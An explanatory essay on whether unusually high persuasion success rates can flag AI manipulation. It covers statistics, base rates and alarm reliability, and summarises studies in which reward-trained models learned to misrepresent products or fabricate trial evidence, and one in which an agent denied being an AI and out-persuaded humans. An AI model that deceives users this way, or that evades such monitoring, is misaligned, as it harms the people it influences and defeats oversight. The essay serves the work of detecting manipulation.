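# Unusually high influence success rates as a warning sign of manipulation

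## How a success rate could reveal manipulation

An AI system's success rate is the share of people it tries to influence who then do or believe what it urges. A rate far above normal is one possible sign that the system has learned to manipulate people. This sign is attractive to overseers because companies already record how often people follow systems that sell, recommend or advise. How useful the sign is depends partly on how persuasion works and partly on statistics.

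Suppose an online shop has an AI assistant that answers questions and suggests products. Based on past months, the shop expects 10% of conversations to end in a sale, but after an update 14% do. The new version may ask better questions and find customers the right kettle sooner, or it may have started telling them that only two kettles are left when the warehouse holds four hundred. The success rate is 14% in either case, and the person who oversees the assistant has to decide whether to investigate. Reading every transcript is impractical for a large shop. Amazon counts more than 400 million users of its shopping assistant in a year, according to *Alexa for Shopping hits 400m users after Amazon blocked Meta’s Muse* (Constantin, 2026).

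### Influence, rational persuasion and manipulation

Influence, broadly, is anything one party does that changes what another believes or does. Rational persuasion does this by giving a person relevant reasons and evidence to weigh. Manipulation does it by bypassing or impairing the person's reasoning, for example through deceit or false urgency. An assistant uses rational persuasion when it truthfully tells a customer who asks about speed that a kettle boils a litre in two minutes. It manipulates the customer if it invents a countdown to the end of a sale.

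In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish rational persuasion, which succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's own scrutiny, from manipulation, which bypasses that scrutiny. Coercion leaves the person's judgement intact but takes away their other options. Manipulation doesn't require falsehoods. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by talking about recent crashes that really happened.

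Philosophers have not settled on a definition of manipulation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts the main accounts into those that treat it as bypassing reason, as trickery, or as pressure short of coercion. Each account leaves out cases that most people would include, and nagging is one example. Carroll and colleagues think manipulation probably has to be covert, so influence that people notice and do not assent to counts as coercion. But a child who openly nags for a phone isn't forcing anyone, and the word "manipulative" still seems to fit. The same is true of an assistant that asks "are you sure?" five times before it lets a customer leave. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that AI researchers also disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence. An overseer therefore has to choose a definition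 before counting anything, and the error rates will depend on that choice.

Akbulut and colleagues also distinguish efficacy, which is how much people change, from propensity, which is how often the system uses manipulative tactics. A success rate measures efficacy. To measure propensity, a person or another model has to read what the system wrote. In their experiments, propensity did not consistently predict efficacy, which is an early reason to doubt that one can be inferred from the other. Some risk assessments make that inference anyway. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts a significant shift of opinion as successful "persuasion and manipulation", and the six models in its attitude-reversal experiment score between 82.2% and 98.8%. Those figures measure how well the models change opinions, but not how many of the changes came from good arguments.

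### How a system learns to manipulate when nobody asked it to

This can all happen without the shop's engineers wanting it. Carroll and colleagues break the problem into incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and the kettle assistant illustrates each one.

A system has an incentive for a behaviour when that behaviour raises its reward in training. If the shop trains the assistant on completed sales, the assistant's message can affect the customer's beliefs, which affect whether the customer buys, which determines the reward. Changing the customer's beliefs in ways that make a purchase more likely therefore raises the reward, whether or not the beliefs are true. The incentive does not guarantee that the assistant will learn to do this, because training may be too short or the model too weak.

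Carroll and colleagues use "intent" to distinguish a system that produces a false countdown once by chance from one that produces such countdowns systematically because they lead to sales. The word doesn't imply that the system has an inner life. Michael Klenk's account of manipulation, as described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, requires less. On his account, a manipulator is negligent, using whatever method works without regard to whether it shows the other person real reasons. This description fits a model trained to make sales rather well.

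Covertness is the degree to which the customer is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. Most customers do not know what an assistant's training rewarded, so assistants are usually covert to some degree. Harm is the hardest of the four to assess, because it requires comparing what the customer did with what they would have done without the assistant, and judging which changes are bad. A blanket rule against influence would not help, because some systems are useful only if they change what people believe. Carroll and colleagues give the example of a tutoring system that chooses the order of maths exercises.

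El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, built a small version of the shop. They took descriptions of electronics from Amazon, had a language model write two sales pitches for each product, and let 20 simulated customers with different personas choose between them. Training kept only the pitch that most customers preferred, and no step checked that pitch against the product description. In one version, a Llama model also learned to predict the customers' comments. Its win rate against its untrained self was then 5.93 percentage points above an even split, and the share of its pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%, although its instructions required it to stay truthful. Taken alone, that rise is weak evidence, because it amounts to three or four extra pitches across 1,024 test products.

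*Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger effect. Two small Qwen models played prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, with a fixed list of evidence for each case, and a larger model played the juror. The reward was the rise in the juror's stated probability of conviction after three rounds of argument, plus a small bonus for correct formatting. Against a stubborn juror who began at 10%, a hundred training steps raised the average gain from 49 points to 86 for the smaller prosecutor model and from 37 to 86 for the larger one. Over the same training, the prosecutors went from inventing about one piece of evidence per trial to more than six, though nobody had told them to invent any.

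### The limit on honest influence

Three patterns in a system's record might reveal manipulation. The first is a success rate far above the base rate, which is the rate to expect from ordinary, honest influence on the same people with the same request. The second is a calibration anomaly, in which the forecast probabilities of what people will do match the observed frequencies suspiciously well, possibly because the system is steering people towards the forecast outcomes. The third is low-variance compliance, meaning success rates that barely differ between people with different needs and views.

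They all rest on the idea that what people need and already believe limits how far honest influence can move them. Some visitors to the shop have a kettle at home, some cannot afford a new one, and some want a teapot. True information should persuade a few of them to buy and put others off. If nearly everyone buys, or people with quite different needs buy at the same rate, the assistant may be persuading them with something other than reasons.

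The economics paper *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives a precise version of this limit, using the example of a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge initially believes that 30% of defendants are guilty, and convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to call, but must report the full outcome. If the investigation uncovers the whole truth, the judge convicts 30% of defendants. The prosecutor can get more convictions by designing a less precise investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 who are guilty and 30 who are innocent. The judge, who knows how the investigation works, concludes that each of these 60 is exactly 50% likely to be guilty, and convicts them all.

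In this example, no honest investigation can lead a rational listener to act in more than 60% of cases. The listener's belief can rise or fall with the evidence, but its average over all possible results must equal the starting belief, p. Suppose the listener acts only when belief reaches a threshold T, and a share s of cases end in action. Those cases contribute at least s × T to the average, so s × T cannot exceed p, and s cannot exceed p/T. Here p is 0.3 and T is 0.5, so the limit is 60%. *Persuasion with Coarse Communication* (2019) proves the same bound for a listener with several possible actions, each with its own threshold.

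Suppose the shop's customers at first think there is a 5% chance that the suggested kettle is right for them, and buy once they are at least 50% sure. Honest evidence can then lead to a sale in at most 10% of conversations, so a success rate of 14% would be over the limit.

Staying under the limit proves little, though. Under the prosecutor's best strategy, the judge reaches the right verdict in 70 cases out of 100, the same as by acquitting everybody, so only the prosecutor benefits. The limit also holds only if the listener knows how the evidence was produced. In a variant of the trial in *Coordination Mechanisms with Partially Specified Probabilities* (2026), full disclosure caps convictions at two-thirds. If the prosecutor withholds how often an innocent defendant would receive each message, the judge can end up convicting every time, even though the prosecutor never lies.

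The Old Bailey experiment offers some support for the idea that honest influence reaches its limit sooner. When Wei and colleagues subtracted a penalty for every misaligned tactic, such as fabrication, misrepresentation or threats, their models used fewer than half as many of these tactics, and the models' power to shift the juror's beliefs grew by only about a quarter. Training on belief shift alone had raised that power by three-quarters for the smaller model and more than doubled it for the larger.

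### Good advice passes the limit too

The values of p and T vary from case to case. If customers in the shop think the kettle has a 7% chance of being right for them instead of 5%, the honest limit rises from 10% to 14%, and the success rate is no longer anomalous. A generous returns policy has the same effect, because people who can send a kettle back will buy when they are 36% confident instead of 50%. An overseer rarely knows p or T to within a few percentage points.

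An assistant's success rate can also rise because it serves people well. If it asks what a customer cooks, how many people live in the house and how much the customer wants to spend, it can suggest a product that is much more likely to be right for that person. This is the main objection to using high success rates to detect manipulation, and it is a serious one, because the quality that a shop most wants from its assistant also produces high success rates.

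The Old Bailey results also support the objection. Wei and colleagues first trained some of their models on clean examples from a stronger model, GPT-5.4-mini, and then applied the same penalty. The larger Qwen model's persuasion improved by 48.5% while its use of misaligned tactics fell by 60.5%, so it had room to improve at honest persuasion. Across 8,800 trials, misrepresentation and fabrication were among the tactics most strongly linked to large shifts in belief, but logical appeals also showed a positive link. A reward for belief shift therefore reinforces honest and dishonest tactics alike.

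Sometimes the success rate rises because the customers have changed, even though the assistant has not. Adobe found that visitors whom AI tools sent to US retail sites in September 2026 converted 90% better than other shoppers (Sugue, 2026, *AI traffic drives higher sales for US retail sites*). A likely reason is that people who have already discussed a purchase with a chatbot arrive partly decided. If the kettle shop's ordinary visitors buy 10% of the time and visitors from AI tools buy 19% of the time, the overall rate reaches 14% once 44% of visitors come from AI tools.

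A success rate can also fail to reveal a rise in manipulation. In one of El and Zou's sales runs with a Qwen model, the share of pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 0.91% to 1.43%, while the success rate improved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. The counts are again small, but an overseer who watched only sales would have missed the increase in misrepresentation.

### Ruling out chance

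Before arguing about causes, the overseer should check that the jump is real. Suppose the expected rate is 10% and the 14% comes from 2,000 conversations. If each conversation is an independent draw with a 10% chance of a sale, the observed rate will wobble around 10% with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.10 × 0.90/2,000) ≈ 0.0067,

or about 0.67 percentage points. The shop expected 200 sales, give or take 13 or so, and got 280. The gap of 4 points is about six standard errors. Luck alone would produce one that wide less than once in ten million tries.

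Real conversations are not fully independent, because the same customer may come back five times and a payday or a cold snap can affect everyone at once. If this doubles the true standard error, the gap shrinks to three standard errors. The expected rate is also an estimate. If it rests on only 2,000 earlier conversations, accounting for its uncertainty alone reduces the gap to just under four standard errors. Chance remains a poor explanation in either case.

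The test cannot show why the rate went up. El and Zou ran one on real people, who saw pairs of product descriptions and picked the one that would make them more likely to buy. They chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), which is 3.78 standard errors above an even split, so the trained model was more persuasive. But in the earlier check, only 2.6% of its pitches misrepresented the product. Even if all of those pitches had won instead of half, that would explain only about 1.3 of the 6.2 extra percentage points. Most of the gain must have come from pitches that passed the check, through better writing or through tricks that the check did not cover.

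The same deviation amounts to more standard errors when there is more data. With a million conversations, the standard error drops to 0.03 percentage points, and a rate of 10.2% is more than six standard errors from the expected rate. A big shop will find statistically significant deviations every week, most of them trivial, so an overseer also needs to look at how large the deviation is in percentage points.

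### How often an alarm is right

Suppose the overseer now automates the check. A flag is an automatic alert that a measurement lies outside its expected range and needs investigation. Imagine 1,000 sales assistants, of which 20 manipulate their customers. The flag fires for 60% of the manipulative ones and for 5% of the honest ones. (The numbers are invented, but the pattern does not depend on them much.)

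| | Flag fires | Flag stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| Honest | 49 | 931 | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

Of the 61 alarms, 12 are true, or about one in five. The share is this low because honest assistants outnumber manipulative ones by 49 to 1, so wrongly flagging even 5% of them produces most of the alarms. People tend to find this surprising because they expect a flag with a 5% false-alarm rate to be right 95% of the time.

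Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, makes the reasoning general. It is simplest in terms of odds:

odds of manipulation after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more often the flag fires for manipulative systems than for honest ones. Here it is 60% divided by 5%, or 12. Before the flag, the odds that a system is manipulative are 20 to 980, or 1 to 49. Multiplying these odds by 12 gives 12 to 49, which is the same probability of about one in five.

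The flag's value as evidence depends entirely on that ratio of detection rate to false alarm rate. If the flag caught all 20 manipulators, the ratio would rise only to 20, and 29% of alarms would be correct. If the overseer instead left detection at 60% and cut false alarms from 5% to 1%, the ratio would rise to 60, and 55% of alarms would be correct. Reducing false alarms therefore helps more than catching the last few manipulators. The ratio can also fall sharply without any change to the flag. If a new generation of models arrived and 30% of honest assistants sold well enough to set it off, the ratio would fall to 2, and about one alarm in 26 would be correct.

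This is also why the six standard errors are little help in deciding whether the assistant is honest. "Less than once in ten million" is the probability of such a result from an ordinary assistant with a 10% success rate, not the probability that this assistant is honest. An honest assistant with an excellent product range can also be six standard errors above 10%, and more data will only move it further. Among 1,000 ordinary assistants, a threshold of three standard errors flags one or two by chance. The other false alarms come from systems that do outperform, and a stricter threshold on sales won't remove them unless manipulators outperform by more.

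A different kind of evidence, such as product returns, can help. Suppose a manipulative assistant is five times as likely as an honest one to have abnormal returns. If that holds among assistants already flagged for their sales, the two ratios multiply to 60, and an assistant flagged by both checks is slightly more likely than not to be manipulative. A second sales check, measured per visitor instead of per conversation, would add almost nothing, because it would also flag the honest high performers that the first one flagged.

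If only one in five flagged assistants is manipulative, the alarm's usefulness depends on how the overseer responds to it. If the overseer reads fifty transcripts for each alarm, that comes to about 3,000 transcripts for a good chance of finding 12 manipulative assistants, which seems worthwhile. Shutting down every flagged assistant would also remove 49 honest ones, including many of the best, and leave eight manipulative ones running.

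## How often persuasion succeeds, for people and for AI

Identifying an unusually high success rate requires knowing what rate is normal. Field experiments since the 1920s have measured how often human salespeople, fundraisers and campaigners succeed, with results ranging from almost none to nearly 30% of the people reached. These results are a poor standard for judging leading AI models, because recent experiments found the models much more persuasive than skilled humans, at least in text conversations.

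### The persuasion rate

A raw success rate includes people who would have acted anyway. If 80% of a town's residents vote in every election, a campaign that sends them all a reminder can report an 80% success rate without having changed anything. Lift corrects for this by subtracting the rate among comparable people who got no reminder. But lift shrinks when few people see the message or when most of them would have acted anyway, so it can make an effective message look weak.

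DellaVigna and Gentzkow (2009), in *Persuasion*, a survey of field evidence from economics, marketing and political science, put different studies on a common scale by using the persuasion rate. This is the share of people who change their behaviour, out of those who receive a message and would not otherwise have acted:

f = 100 × (yT − yC) / ((eT − eC) × (1 − y0))

Here yT and yC are the shares of the treatment and control groups who act, so yT − yC is the lift. The shares who receive the message are eT and eC, and y0 is the share who would act without a message. Researchers often cannot observe y0, so they use yC instead.

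In an example from DellaVigna and Gentzkow, a mailing that raises turnout by only one percentage point has a persuasion rate of 50%. Suppose that 10% of the treatment group received the mailing and that 80% of people vote anyway. Out of every 100 people in the group, ten received it, and eight of those ten would have voted regardless. That left two people to persuade, and one of them voted.

The same calculation works for the kettle shop. Suppose it hides the assistant from a randomly chosen holdout group, and 6% of that group buy something. Of the other visitors, 40% open the assistant and 9% buy something. The lift is 3 points, and the persuasion rate is 3 / (0.40 × 0.94), or about 8%. The shop can measure exposure precisely because every conversation is logged, but most field researchers don't know how many people open a catalogue or read a letter. In such cases DellaVigna and Gentzkow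 assume that everybody did, which makes the result a lower bound. The formula also assumes that everyone who receives the message and isn't already convinced is equally easy to persuade, which is rarely true.

### How much depends on the request and the audience

The figures that DellaVigna and Gentzkow collected all predate 2010, and none involves AI. They do show that the success rate of honest, or at least ordinary, persuasion can vary widely.

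| What people were asked to do, and how | Acted without it | Acted with it | Persuasion rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apply for a loan, by a letter with a woman's photo instead of none | 8.5% | 9.1% | 0.6% |
| Vote, by one to three posted cards | 42.2% | 42.8% | 1.0% |
| Give to a university computer lab, by a letter reporting little money raised so far | 0% | 3.7% | 3.7% |
| Buy clothes, by 17 catalogues instead of 12 (infrequent customers) | 33.9% | 36.7% | 4.3% |
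| Buy clothes, by 17 catalogues instead of 12 (frequent customers) | 66.8% | 69.1% | 7.0% |
| Give to the same computer lab, by a letter reporting a lot of money raised so far | 0% | 8.2% | 8.2% |
| Vote, by a visit to the door | 44.8% | 47.2% | 15.6% |
| Give to a university centre, by a visit to the door | 0% | 10.8% | 29.7% |

(The zeros for donations are assumptions, since hardly anyone gives to such a cause unprompted.)

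A visit to the door was about fifteen times as effective as a few cards at getting people to vote. The letters for the computer lab listed different amounts as already raised by the university, and this difference alone more than doubled the share of people who gave. DellaVigna and Gentzkow think the larger sum probably worked as a sign of the project's quality, which would make it a reason to give. That explanation fits less well for a Swiss charity letter. Without a gift, 12.2% of recipients donated, compared with 20.6% when the envelope also held four postcards designed by schoolchildren. The postcards are little evidence of how well the charity spends its money. Whether the extra eight percentage points came from manipulation or ordinary gratitude depends on how the overseer defines manipulation.

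Extra clothing catalogues produced a smaller lift among frequent customers than among infrequent ones (2.3 points against 2.8), but a higher persuasion rate, because two-thirds of the frequent customers were going to buy something anyway. An overseer could therefore rank two sales assistants in one order by lift and in the opposite order by persuasion rate.

Ordinary advertising often has an effect too small to measure. DellaVigna and Gentzkow cite reviews of many advertising experiments in which a large share of the ads had no detectable effect on sales. In one experiment with more than 1.5 million Yahoo users, the group assigned to see a retailer's ads spent 3% more than the control group, but even with that many people, the difference could have been due to chance. A company may therefore need a great deal of data to establish a base rate for honest sales talk.

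Elections provide the clearest evidence that the same methods can work on one question and fail on another. In *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, Kalla and Broockman (2017) pooled 40 field experiments on American campaigns that sent mail, made phone calls, knocked on doors or bought advertising, and added nine studies of their own with a canvassing organisation, Working America. In the pooled experiments, contact within two months of a general election changed the candidate choice of about one voter in 800. The most optimistic figure they thought the evidence could support was one in 175. Their own studies found an average effect of zero, even though the canvassers talked to voters face to face.

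When the vote was on a ballot measure, such as a sales tax or a sentencing law, similar kinds of contact moved 3.2 voters in 100. Kalla and Broockman argue that general elections differ because voters have a party label to go by and, by the last weeks, have already heard every argument they are likely to remember. A canvasser who repeats those arguments adds no new evidence, so a rational listener has no reason to change their vote. An AI system that changed three votes in 100 would be about average in a ballot-measure campaign, but in the last weeks of a general election that rate would be more than twenty times the norm.

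Campaign contact many months before a general election often seemed to persuade voters when researchers measured its effect immediately. In the studies that measured again later, the effect had disappeared by election day.

Even within one election, a persuader can raise its success rate by choosing better whom to approach. In a summary for campaigners, Kalla and Broockman (2017) describe how Working America ran experiments early in the campaign to find which groups of voters were open to persuasion, then sent canvassers to those groups. In one state, this gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing voters by polls, experience and intuition. An AI system that learns whom to contact could improve in the same way without changing its messages. However, its success rate would rise just as much if it learned to seek out people who are easy to deceive.

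### Published success rates are too high

Taking a base rate from the research literature is risky for an overseer who has no data of their own. The best evidence of this comes from nudges, which are small changes to how a choice is presented, such as a simpler letter or a reminder. Nudges don't forbid any options or change financial incentives.

*RCTs to Scale* (DellaVigna and Linos, 2020) compared randomised trials of nudges from two sources. Academic journals supplied 26 trials, which tested 74 nudges on about half a million people. Two American "nudge units", which run such trials for government agencies, supplied 126 trials, which tested 243 nudges on more than 23 million people. The nudge units had kept a record of every trial they ran, including the ones that failed. The average nudge raised the share of people who did what it encouraged by 8.7 percentage points in the journal trials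 and by 1.4 points in the nudge units' trials.

Much of the gap comes from selective publication of small trials. The typical nudge in the journals was tested on 484 people, too few to reliably detect an effect smaller than 6.3 points. If a nudge's true effect is 2 points, most trials of that size will be inconclusive, and researchers tend not to publish inconclusive results. A few trials will show 8 points by chance, and journals publish those. DellaVigna and Linos found over four times as many papers whose best result just cleared the usual threshold for statistical significance as papers whose best result just missed it. They estimated that a trial with no significant result had about a one in ten chance of being published. Correcting for this lowered the average effect in the journals to 3.2 points, though with a wide margin of error. The nudge units typically tested about 10,000 people,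 so they could detect effects as small as 0.8 points.

In the 2022 *Econometrica* version of their article, DellaVigna and Linos attribute about 70% of the gap to selective publication, made worse by small samples. Most of the rest comes from differences between the nudges. For example, academics more often approached people in person, while the nudge units relied on letters and emails.

If the base rate is set too high, a flag based on it can miss suspicious results. An overseer who expected an honest reminder to achieve 8.7 points would not question a system that achieved 6, which is more than four times the nudge units' average. People who know the literature also overestimate these effects. When DellaVigna and Linos asked researchers and practitioners to predict the nudge units' average effect, the median guess was 4 points. People who worked on nudges professionally were much closer,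 at 1.95. A company's own records, if they include failures, are a better source for the base rate than published successes.

### AI against the best human persuaders

The human figures would still be useful if AI systems persuaded people about as well as humans do. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested this in four experiments between October 2025 and May 2026, reported in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. The experiments included 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to be persuaded.

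In the first three experiments, British participants rated how far they agreed with a policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged text messages with a persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and rated the proposal again. The persuader was a human or an AI model, assigned at random, and participants were not told which. A control group chatted with ChatGPT about something unrelated to politics. The effects below are a kind of lift, measured as the difference from the control group in average agreement after the conversation, in points on the 100-point scale. They do not show what share of people changed sides.

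| Persuader | Preparation | Effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | None | 4.7 |
| 19 professional canvassers | Issues sent a week ahead | 6.9 |
| 87 of the best performers in a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | About three hours of practice in the tournament | 7.2 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 |
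| 43 of the same debaters, after coaching | About eight more hours with a coaching tool | 9.7 |
| Leading AI models | An instruction to persuade with facts and evidence | 13.9 |

The AI figure comes from the first two experiments, and adding the third lowers it to about 12.9. Either way, the AI was well ahead, although the researchers had designed the contest to favour the humans. The debaters chose which proposals everyone would argue about, and the best of them could win £1,000 on top of a bonus for each conversation. The canvassers had held a median of about 10,000 conversations over their careers.

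The coaching tool let debaters chat with the AI that had beaten them and read its instructions. It also showed them how much each of their old conversations had persuaded the other person, and what the AI would have written at any point. After two four-hour sessions with the tool, the debaters wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness improved by only about one point, which could have been chance.

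Averages could hide a few exceptional persuaders, so Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated an effect for each human persuader in the first two experiments. They made 318 estimates for 275 people, since the coached debaters counted twice. None exceeded the AI's average, and the highest was 9.9 points. Their method pulls each person's noisy score towards the group average, which could hide someone who really was exceptional. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 scored above the AI by a margin that would pass an ordinary significance test. Chance alone could produce about 16 such results in that many comparisons, so the three are weak evidence that any of these people was better than the AI.

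The experiments also measured how many opponents were won over, which is closer to what an overseer would record. Among participants who had opposed the proposal at the start, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% for the different groups of human persuaders. The AI's lead over humans was larger among people who began fairly hostile to the proposal (8.7 points) than among those who began fairly favourable (3.7 points), perhaps because the latter had less room to move.

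People can change their survey answers without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, or to one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity Save the Children. They could then give any part of a £1 bonus to that charity. Compared with the control group, the canvassers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. Most of the AI's advantage over the canvassers came from larger gifts. The share of people who gave anything was only 6 percentage points higher with the AI, so an overseer who counted only donors would have seen a much smaller difference.

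These conversations all took place by text between strangers, with paid participants who had agreed to talk. Hackenburg and colleagues note that experienced salespeople or negotiators might do better than the people they recruited, and that a friend or family doctor may have more influence than any stranger could. But online sales assistants also talk to strangers by text, so these results are more relevant to the kettle shop than the older figures for catalogues and doorsteps.

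### Why the AI won

In the first experiment, human debaters took about 95 seconds to write a reply of 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. For the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues made some of the AI models wait about 92 seconds before each reply and keep their messages to about 55 words.

Slowing the AI down reduced its persuasive effect by 4.2 points. This left it level with the coached debaters, with an estimated difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error under two points either way. Its conversations had as many turns as those of the unrestricted AI, so the loss did not come from people leaving early. Participants rated its arguments as weaker and said they had learned less from it. They also felt less understood by it, but that drop was only about half as large.

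The restriction also cut the number of checkable factual claims per conversation, from about 37 for the unrestricted AI to about 12 for the slowed-down version. Hackenburg and colleagues compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with AI, and plotted each group's persuasive effect against its average number of claims on a logarithmic scale, where each doubling is an equal step. A straight line accounted for 89% of the variation between groups (R² = 0.89). After they adjusted for the number of claims, there was no clear difference between human and AI persuaders.

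This is good evidence that the volume of information matters, but the number of claims doesn't fully explain persuasiveness. Coaching raised the debaters' claims by 1.6 per conversation, or 54%, which implies they ended up making between four and five. The slowed-down AI made more than twice as many and was no more persuasive. The evidence also rests on only thirteen averages. The researchers can't tell whether people weigh each claim, respond to the one argument that suits them, or take a long list as a sign of a strong case.

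The explanation matters for judging whether the AI's advantage is legitimate. If people weigh the claims, the AI is persuading them rationally and has more evidence to draw on. If they are overwhelmed by 294 words at a time and stop checking, the influence comes closer to impairing their judgement. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that views formed without much scrutiny tend to fade sooner, so if people had stopped checking, the AI's effect should have faded faster than the humans' did.

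They tested this in September 2026 by contacting participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. Among those who answered, the AI's effect had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The AI had kept about 14% of its effect and the humans about 5%, which suggests the AI's gains were not especially shallow. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new gift four and a half months later.

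Most of the opinion change in these experiments had disappeared within a year, regardless of who produced it, so people later reverting to their earlier opinion is weak evidence of manipulation unless it happens more often than usual. An overseer who measures a system's success months after the conversation also shouldn't compare it with a base rate measured on the same day as the conversation.

### False claims worked as well as true ones

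If the AI's advantage comes from information, it matters whether the information is correct. Hackenburg and colleagues ran every persuader's messages through an automated fact-checker. The number of accurate claims predicted persuasion less well than the total number of claims did (an R² of 0.75 instead of 0.89), and inaccurate claims were about as strongly linked to attitude change as accurate ones. Participants hardly noticed when claims were false. The correlation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that their partner had "lied or made things up" was only 0.05, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants also felt they had learned as much from false claims as from true ones.

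These are correlations, since nobody assigned participants at random to hear true or false claims. But they suggest that overseers can't rely on users to complain when an assistant misleads them. Satisfaction ratings taken straight after a conversation would probably miss most of the false claims too.

In an earlier set of experiments on what makes AI models persuasive, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults each discuss one of 707 political issues with one of 19 models. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* reports that 81% of the 466,769 claims checked were accurate, but that the methods that made models more persuasive usually made them less accurate.

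Instructing a model to concentrate on facts and evidence was the most effective of eight strategies. It shifted attitudes by 10.6 points on average, compared with 8.3 for a plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. With one version of GPT-4o, the fact-based instruction also cut the share of accurate claims from 78% to 62%. Another method was to generate at least a dozen replies at each turn and send the one a second model predicted would be most persuasive. This made the open models in the study 2.3 points more persuasive and 2.2 points less accurate. When the researchers combined everything that raised persuasion, they estimated an effect of 15.9 points, with nearly 30% of claims inaccurate instead of the usual 16%. Tailoring messages to the individual, which many people worry about, never added more than one point.

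So a very persuasive model may well be less truthful, which gives some support to using success rates as a warning sign. But the falsehoods don't seem to have made the model more persuasive. When the researchers told a large Llama model to use made-up information, it made slightly more false claims and was, if anything, slightly less persuasive. Across all their experiments, inaccurate claims had no additional effect after controlling for the total number of claims. More likely, a model pushed to produce more facts runs out of accurate ones.

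A high success rate could be a useful warning sign without a causal link to inaccuracy, but the two would have to occur together reliably, and here they did not. Training the open models on examples of successful conversations made them about 5 points more accurate and left their persuasiveness unchanged. An overseer watching only the success rate could not have told the more accurate models from the originals. It is also debatable whether a false claim counts as manipulation when a model makes it because it has run out of true ones. Such a claim misleads the user as much as a deliberate lie, but under definitions that require an aim to deceive, it would be a mistake.

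### An AI that deceived on purpose

The AI models in those experiments had instructions to argue with evidence. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) built one to deceive people. They were studying romance-baiting, a fraud in which criminals spend weeks gaining someone's affection or friendship by text before steering them to a fake investment site.

The 22 participants believed they were in a study of how people form relationships online. Each texted two partners on WhatsApp for a week, for at least 15 minutes a day with each. One was a human and the other was an AI agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The agent had an invented life story and instructions to deny being an AI. It made typing errors, paused before it replied, sent messages in short bursts and went offline at night. Both partners followed a seven-day plan that the researchers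 adapted from real scammers' handbooks, but kept the conversations platonic. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

The AI got 46% of participants to comply, while the human partners got 18%. Participants also rated the AI higher on trust, and one described it as "a very good listener". Participants sent the AI at least 70% of their messages.

The result fits the larger experiments, but it is much less certain. With 22 people, 46% is about ten participants and 18% is four. If the two sets of answers are treated as independent, the gap is only about two standard errors. The apps also differed. The human partners recommended a puzzle game, while the AI recommended a productivity tool, which may have appealed to more people. In the press, Prada (2026) called the human partners scammers in *AI Chatbots Are Better at Scamming People Than Human Scammers,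 Study Finds*, but they were university recruits with six hours of training. Gressel and colleagues say that real scammers, who have months of practice and work under threat, would probably do better.

The 46% looks unremarkable to an overseer. It is close to the 48% of opponents who changed their minds after an AI argued with them about policy. The two requests are too different for the similarity to mean anything in itself, but it shows that an overseer can't interpret a success rate without knowing the base rate for that particular request. Scanning the messages with standard tools wouldn't have helped either. Gressel and colleagues ran romance-baiting conversations through three widely used safety filters, which flagged none of them, because each message on its own looks like ordinary kindness.

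### The base rate has to come from comparable AI systems

A threshold based on human performance would flag nearly every capable AI persuader. Elite debaters shifted attitudes by an average of 8.3 points. In the last of the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues measured shifts of 8.6 and 11.8 points for two versions of GPT-4o, 10.5 for GPT-4.5 and 9.1 for Grok 3. A threshold of 8.3 points would have flagged all four, though the comparison is rough because the issues and control groups differed.

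A flag that fires for every system has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it provides no evidence of manipulation. Setting the threshold at a multiple of the human rate would not separate deceptive systems from others. Gressel and colleagues' deceptive agent achieved about two and a half times the compliance of its human counterparts. The AI fundraiser, which was instructed to explain what a donation would achieve, had more than three times the effect of professional canvassers. A threshold at twice the human rate would flag both, and one at three times would flag only the fundraiser.

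The comparison group should therefore be other AI systems that make the same request to similar people. They should also write at a similar length and speed, since slowing a model down reduced its effect by about 4 points. The outcome measure has to match too, because the same conversations can look very different when measured by the number of donors, the amount of money given or the shift on a 100-point scale. For the kettle shop, this means comparing the assistant with its earlier versions and with other assistants that sell kitchen equipment to people who are already browsing. A holdout group is also needed to show how many people would have bought a kettle anyway. Whether manipulative assistants would then stand out depends on how much manipulation adds to what the same model can achieve through open persuasion.

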